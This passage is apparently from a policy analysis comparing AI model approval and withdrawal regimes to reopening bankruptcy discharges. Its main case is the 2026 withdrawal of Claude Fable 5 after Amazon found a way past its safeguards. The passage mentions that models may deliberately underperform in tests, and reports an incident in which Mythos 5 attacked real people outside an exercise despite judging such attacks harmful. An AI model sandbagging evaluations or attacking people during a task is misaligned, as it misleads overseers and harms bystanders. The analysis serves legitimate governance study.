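Tillipman describes how government purchasing could make the review compulsory more slowly. An agency buying AI services can make participation in the review a condition of bidding, or count it in a bidder's favour. Its main contractor can then demand the same of its suppliers, so the requirement can reach a developer that has never signed a government contract. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud computing, developed in a similar way. It started as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition for selling cloud services to them, and was later written into statute.

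She also warns against treating the NSA's designation as a seal of approval. It is a classified label for a risky model, and the order does not stop the NSA director from applying it to a model whose developer never asked. The director could presumably apply it to the March model in June. The label would not by itself take the model off the market, but agencies might attach consequences to it in their contracts, and the developer would have no remedy under the order.

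*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examined a leaked draft of the order in May, after Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. The draft allowed 90 days for the review. Opponents feared that a voluntary system would turn into licensing, but Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, considered the draft about as mild as a serious government response could be. They worried more about having no settled process, because officials would then negotiate with companies case by case and overreact in a crisis.

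The events of June support parts of both arguments. Trump had signed the order by then, with the 90 days cut to 30, but the voluntary process did not stop the Commerce Department from acting under export-control powers that the order does not mention. Conner's "licence" therefore depends mostly on a threat from outside the framework, and repealing the order would leave that threat in place.

If the White House is right, there is no federal approval to reopen. The March release was the company's own decision, and the researchers' discovery in June changes its legal position only if another power, such as export controls, applies. If Conner is right, there is an informal approval, but no published standard or findings against which to check what the developer disclosed.

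Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would write federal oversight of such models into law.

### California, New York and Illinois

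Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three require disclosure rather than approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came first. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses serious risks, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Developers of all sizes must also publish a transparency report on a new model by the time they deploy it, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The framework and the report are the closest equivalent in US law to a debtor's schedules, but no state official has to accept them before the model goes on sale.

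California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. Legislators weakened this rule before passing it by exempting statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

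Suppose the developer in the example had published its March finding that the model could not break into well-defended systems. If the developer had tested thoroughly and believed the finding, the statement would probably fall within the exception even though it was wrong. If its engineers had already seen the model break into such a system, the state could seek up to $1 million. The model would not have to come off the market in either case.

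The word "reasonable" may make this exception narrower than the one for debtors. A careless debtor can still make an honest mistake, but a developer that declared its model harmless after asking it one question would have trouble calling that statement reasonable, even if it acted in good faith. California's rule could thus encourage better elicitation without penalising every failure to find something.

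A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). If a company's framework promises to retest a model when outsiders report a new capability, and the company ignores such a report, the state has a case against it even if everything the company said earlier was true. Because a vaguer promise would carry less risk, the rule also gives companies a reason to promise little.

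New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on January 1, 2027, follow the same pattern, with higher penalties for repeat offenders. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has a good-faith exception like California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws expressly bar private lawsuits. California leaves penalties to its attorney general, but employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a problem can sue, according to Wilson Sonsini. An outside researcher can therefore report a false statement but cannot sue over it the way a creditor can sue to revoke a discharge.

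One Illinois requirement looks more like a licence. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fees. The statement covers the company's identity, locations, ownership and contacts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer could therefore complete it fully without disclosing anything about what its model can do. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that information goes into separate summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, which must also state how far outside evaluators took part.

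Illinois is also the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 and check whether the developer followed its own framework. An auditor might learn that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but has no duty to run the test itself to look for undisclosed capabilities.

### The European Union

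The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not require prior approval for general-purpose models either. But it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the market after release, which no US official can do under the state laws or the executive order.

Under the EU AI Act, every developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but can release the model without the Commission's approval or a reply to the notification.

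If the researchers in the example published their results in June, the case could proceed under Articles 92 and 93. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk. The office can then evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

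The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can face a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

The Commission can restrict a model without proving that the developer hid anything, so even an honest developer might lose the right to sell its model. Under a separate rule, a developer can also be fined for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Bankruptcy law similarly separates reopening a case from revoking a discharge.

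A developer can sometimes settle the matter by promising to reduce the risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This declaration is the closest thing in the Act to a closing order for a general-purpose model. The article does not say what happens if the promise was based on incomplete information, a problem that section 350(b) addresses for bankruptcy cases.

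The duties of developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month.

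The high-risk rules include something like an approval. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, but some systems, including certain biometric ones and many regulated products, will need a certificate from an independent testing organisation called a notified body. To get a certificate, the developer will have to submit a technical file. Under Article 44, certificates last at most five years for regulated products and four for other systems, and renewal requires a new assessment.

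The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. It must give reasons, and the developer can appeal. Certificates also expire, so someone has to reassess the system even if nobody has complained, whereas a closed bankruptcy stays closed until somebody asks to reopen it. But certificates apply to particular systems, such as a scanner that uses AI to spot tumours, and the general-purpose model a system is built on may never need one.

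### China

China comes closest to requiring an approval for general-purpose models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies register such a service before launching it. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

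The filing rules date from 2022 and originally covered recommendation algorithms. Article 33 requires the regulator to revoke a filing that a company obtained by concealing relevant circumstances or submitting false material. The regulator can also issue a warning and, in serious cases, fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large company, but losing the filing could matter a great deal. None of the American or European rules described above makes concealment itself a ground for cancelling an approval.

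It would be hard to accuse the developer in the example of concealment if it had not known in March that its model could break into secure systems. The regulator has another option under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, which lets it order corrections when a provider breaks the rules, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

The filing might never have required the company to disclose the hacking capability. China's detailed 2024 security requirements focus on training data and forbidden output, with political content listed first. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions to check what its model will write. A service can pass that assessment without anyone measuring how well the model attacks computer networks, so registration in China is a real approval but may cover little of what worries American officials.

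### The companies' own sign-offs

For a model released in the United States, the closest equivalent to closing a bankruptcy case is usually the developer's own sign-off. The leading companies publish policies on how they decide to release a model, but these cover the period before release in much more detail than what happens if a released model proves more capable than expected.

Anthropic once made the firmest promise to withdraw a model. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, committed it to act if a model turned out to have passed a danger threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic would add temporary protections at once and, if it could not make them adequate, withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Version 3, from February 2026, moved away from such fixed commitments and relied more on published risk reports, due every three to six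 months. These reports give outsiders a regular chance to ask what has changed since a model was approved, but they are weaker than a promise to withdraw it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required the company to reassess a model if an update proved unexpectedly capable, or if the company changed how it deployed the model so much that the earlier report no longer reasonably applied. These triggers fit a changed product better than they fit the example, where the model is the same in June as it was in March and only people's knowledge of it has changed.

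Google DeepMind addressed that situation more directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework provided for changes to a model's safeguards, and to the written argument that the model is safe, if monitoring after release showed a need for them. An internal governance body would review any major change. Under the framework, the company itself would decide when a discovery was serious enough.

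In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, accept independent audits and have a board committee review internal reports, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

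A developer usually has little to gain from reopening its own sign-off, unlike Yolanda Lopez, who had a lawsuit to save. California's penalty for breaking a published framework therefore matters more than its size suggests, because it gives someone outside the company a reason to ask whether the promised review took place.

| Rules | Is there an approval? | What must the developer disclose? | Who can withdraw it or the model? | On what ground? |
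|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Not in law; critics see one in practice | Nothing compulsory; it can offer access to the model | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department has used export controls | None in the order |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No; Illinois requires a company filing | A safety framework and reports on new models | No procedure based on capability; attorneys general can seek fines | For fines: false statements or breaches of the framework, among others |
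| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Documents on request; notice of models with systemic risk | The European Commission | Necessary and appropriate action, such as against a serious systemic risk |
| EU certificates for some high-risk systems | Yes, once the postponed rules apply | A technical file | The notified body | The system no longer meets the requirements |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Yes, in practice | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | The Cyberspace Administration | Concealment or false material; serious or uncorrected violations |
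| Company policies | Only the company's own sign-off | Whatever the policy or state law requires | The company | Its own judgment under its policy |

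## How capabilities missed at approval come to light

In the earlier example, researchers show in June that a model released in March can break into well-defended computer systems after all. How the law should treat the developer depends largely on what the developer knew.

The developer's engineers might have watched the model break in during February and left the result out of the file, like the restaurant owner who put his business's cash in a safe and left it off his schedules. It may also have been that nobody knew, because nobody had run a long enough test. The people who filed for bankruptcy without realising that they had claims over pelvic mesh were in the same position.

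A file can also include a capability whose importance everyone underrates. It might show that the model got into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and the regulator might decide that real attackers would need a more reliable tool. Jeanie Adair's trustee underrated her lawsuit in much the same way.

Under the bankruptcy rules, the underrated capability is the only one that usually would not justify reopening the approval. The developer would risk losing its protection from penalties only if it had concealed a capability.

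The comparison fails on timing because a capability may have no definite starting date. In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, there is nearly always an answer to whether an asset existed on the day of the petition. If the June researchers simply gave the March model more time, it already had the capability in March, but if they first trained it on thousands of hacking exercises, they may have created something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends its reach.

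A capability found with a new tool is harder to classify. If the researchers relied on software released in May, no tester could have obtained the June result in March, even though the model had not changed since then. Blaming the developer for missing it would be unfair, but the danger to the public is the same.

Some developers try to allow for later improvements. In its safety framework, one company promises to test its models with the tools an attacker might currently add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 25 percent on its explanation of how it accounts for improvements after training, and recommended more detail. Even a framework with a perfect score would not have covered the software released in May.

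### Longer tests and better tools

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when testers draw out its abilities better. Many recent measurements of this gap concern computing budgets. A model works through a task in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers usually stop it after a set number to save money.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how much a model's results depend on when the test stops. It rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, that length rose for one recent model from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two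 hours to 14.

The gap is much smaller on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
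| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. A regulator could reasonably worry less about a small budget in a medical test than in a mathematical one.

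McFadyen and colleagues also let models revise their answers. Their figures imply that models got about 24 percent of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right at first and about 33 percent after revising. When the software also told the models whether each answer was correct, they reached about 50 percent. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails, although it would be cheating in an exam.

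AI models solve more hacking tasks when they are given more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A full evaluation costs far more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each, but a criminal needs only one success. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get them.

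One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could truthfully have reported a success rate of zero.

However, testing with a larger budget may still miss some of a model's capabilities. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so equal gains required ever larger increases in the budget. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Nobody has yet found the point at which testers can safely stop on these tasks.

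Tools also matter, though their effect is harder to isolate. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the safety group Apollo Research's observation that models often fail a task without tools and succeed with them. AISI gave its models software that summarised their earlier work so that they could continue for longer, but acknowledged that it could not precisely separate the software's contribution from the model's. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about a capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it describes how testers drew the capability out. A model may also deliberately underperform, so even a test with a generous budget can give a misleading score.

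A single test result can depend on many conditions, as AISI's hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, shows. It simulates a well-defended company network, with no weakness planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

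But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. An approval file that recorded only the result, "12 out of 12", would omit most of what a later reviewer needed.

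### Further training

Anyone who has a model's trained parameters can train it further, so a developer that publishes them cannot control what the model later becomes. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst outcome before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's safety advisers likewise concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level.

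This is the closest equivalent to a debtor listing property she might acquire later. It gave OpenAI a much better basis for its decision than testing the original model alone, but it measured only what OpenAI's own methods could achieve in 2025. Someone with better methods or training data could get more capability from the same parameters today. Open models "come with no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, so a regulator could then correct its finding but could not recall the copies.

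Closed models change too, because developers keep training them. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. AISI reported that the earlier version completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

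With so few attempts, luck could account for much of the rise from three to six. But both versions had the same name, so an approval for "Claude Mythos Preview" would not make clear which one the regulator had examined. If the later version proved dangerous, the developer could say, perhaps correctly, that the earlier file was accurate.

### Outside researchers and incidents

Outsiders may find capabilities the developer missed because they try different things. For instance, a report by Amazon on Claude Fable 5 figured in that model's withdrawal in June 2026. Specialist companies also test models, but they often compare a new model with its predecessor. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

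Those differences are large, but they do not show that anyone had missed a capability in GPT-5.6 Sol. To show that, a researcher has to test the version the regulator approved and get better results than the file reported. AISI and Irregular did something similar in their March study, when they gave larger budgets to both older and newer models. The older models also improved, but by less.

Incidents can reveal what no tester thought to look for. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs, AISI unexpectedly found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the exercise, through software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently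 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

This incident happened during a test, and it revealed more about what Mythos 5 would do without being asked than about what it could do. An approval file could describe a model's hacking skill accurately and still be wrong about what the model would do unasked. A law that allowed reopening an approval only for an undisclosed capability might not cover such a case, even if the behaviour worried the regulator more than the skill did.

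A regulator can learn from an incident only if someone reports it. President Trump's AI task force announced on October 9, 2026, that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Until then, the government relied mainly on developers' disclosures and whatever outsiders noticed.

### Who can retest a model

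Anyone with enough computing power can retest an open model. Outsiders testing a closed model usually get the public version, with its safeguards on. If that version does not produce an attack program when asked, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. They need the developer's help to test the model without safeguards.

Leading developers have given AISI that help since 2023, but only voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new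 models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) described this as AISI's second setback of the month.

A US official told Politico that the request for US review first applied "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable argument for the US going first, but it also meant that the US could decide whether another government got to check a model that its own citizens would use.

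The White House dropped the request within weeks. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access, but added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By November 10 AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so access had resumed in practice, at least to OpenAI's models.

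Developers have good reason to be careful about such access, because a model without safeguards is dangerous if it escapes the tester's control. The July incident happened at one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world. On October 1, AISI published an account of how it had tightened security for its evaluations and what it still had to do.

Voluntary access fails when reviewers most need it, because a developer that has concealed a capability can refuse to help anyone look for it. A debtor, by contrast, cannot refuse to let the trustee see the house. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, but AISI and independent researchers cannot.

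### Proving that the developer knew

A successful retest in June proves that the March file was incomplete, but not that anyone lied. A big elicitation gap can even support the developer's account, because it shows how easily an honest tester could have missed the capability.

A reviewer could start by repeating the developer's own test on the version it submitted, with the same tools and budget. If the model breaks in only with ten times the budget, the file was probably an honest account of a limited test. If it breaks in easily under the original conditions, the developer would need to explain why its own result was different.

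How often the model succeeds also matters. Assuming that attempts are independent, a model that gets in on 30 percent of them will fail ten in a row less than 3 percent of the time. A developer that claims ten straight failures under those conditions was either very unlucky or not telling the truth. If the model gets in only once in 200 attempts, ten straight failures are to be expected, since they will happen about 95 percent of the time.

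This comparison is possible only if the file records the version, tools, budget and number of attempts, and if somebody has kept the old version. Developers replace models often, and a reviewer who has only the current version will struggle to show what the earlier one could do.

Even a clear mismatch is only indirect evidence. Direct evidence would have to come from the company's records, such as test logs, messages between engineers and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Companies sometimes create a dated public record. In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. OpenAI defines the critical level partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It had rated its earlier models one level lower.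 If OpenAI had later told a regulator that Astra was clearly below the critical level, a reviewer could have compared the two statements.

The wording also shows that a developer can suspect a capability without being sure of it. OpenAI said only that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. A developer may have a worrying result from one run, a disagreement among its engineers and no firm conclusion. If a regulator asked only whether the model had a dangerous capability, the developer could answer "no" in good faith, so the regulator would do better to ask what the developer had been unable to rule out.

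A developer that avoided learning what its model could do would be the hardest to catch. It could test the model on a small budget, see no break-ins and file a truthful report. But if the model's scores were still rising when testing stopped, the developer had good reason to know the model could do more. AISI treats such a score as a lower bound and recommends that evaluators publish results across a range of budgets instead of a single figure. If regulators required those results in the file, a developer that had stopped early could not easily claim it had no warning.

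## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the clearance of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after outside researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards. It was the first released AI model that the government had forced off the market. The withdrawal is the closest real parallel to reopening a closed bankruptcy, although the researchers had not found a capability that Anthropic had failed to disclose.

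### Launch, report and shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. A user who got past all the safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos 5.

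Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic warned at launch that its safeguards were not perfect and that people would probably find some bypasses.

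The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's own review and testing revealed no significant concerns. It is less clear whether the government had approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that it had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said only that Anthropic had told officials its plans several times and that they had not objected.

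Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

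Shortly after 1 p.m. the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice", to have a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the passage. The restriction covered many foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

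### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account the following day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

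Other officials blamed the company's attitude. One complained that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the government had not restricted other companies' models because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

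Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only orally. The company considered the reported bypass narrow and the software flaws it exposed minor. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

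Anthropic later tested its claim that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

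Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 outside security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

The officials' best argument is that any hole in Fable 5's filters, serious or not, was a reason to worry about what else might get through. Anthropic had itself described the abilities behind those filters as too dangerous for the public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But the same argument applied on June 9, when officials already knew that the filters were imperfect and let the launch go ahead.

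The bypass may not have been the only reason for the letter. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

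Anthropic was also in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". A White House official told Axios that this dispute was unrelated.

### The terms of return

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model.

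Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter stops more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. An older model answers the blocked requests. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts never concluded that the original safeguards were weak.

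Anthropic also made promises that went beyond this bypass. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

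Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. He did not declare the matter closed, which the European Commission can do when it accepts a developer's commitments.

The two sides had argued for more than two weeks about how serious the bypass was without an agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria for it.

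| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts' work |
| Breadth | It helps with a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

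If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain and probably on breadth, though it could score high on the other two. The scale would help a regulator tell a weak filter from a serious new danger. But Anthropic's proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores, or what score would justify taking a model off the market. For the most severe bypasses, such as one attackers were using to devastate a power grid, the company promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately, but it did not promise to withdraw the model.

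### GPT-5.6 and the July break-in

OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was offline. It had been showing the White House what the model could do since before Fable 5 went offline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, all approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

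OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated that Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that such tests could not cover every way people might use the model. This disclosure was more careful than a plain statement that the model was safe, and it gave a later reviewer specific claims to check.

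The Commerce Department's testers then examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. By July 7 OpenAI had what Axios called a green light, and it launched the model publicly on July 9. The White House denied approving the launch. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

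Nobody outside the government knew what a company had to do to satisfy it, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know either. On June 22, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released an update to a specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Similar scores on one test do not prove that two models are equally dangerous. The White House did not respond when Axios asked about the difference in treatment.

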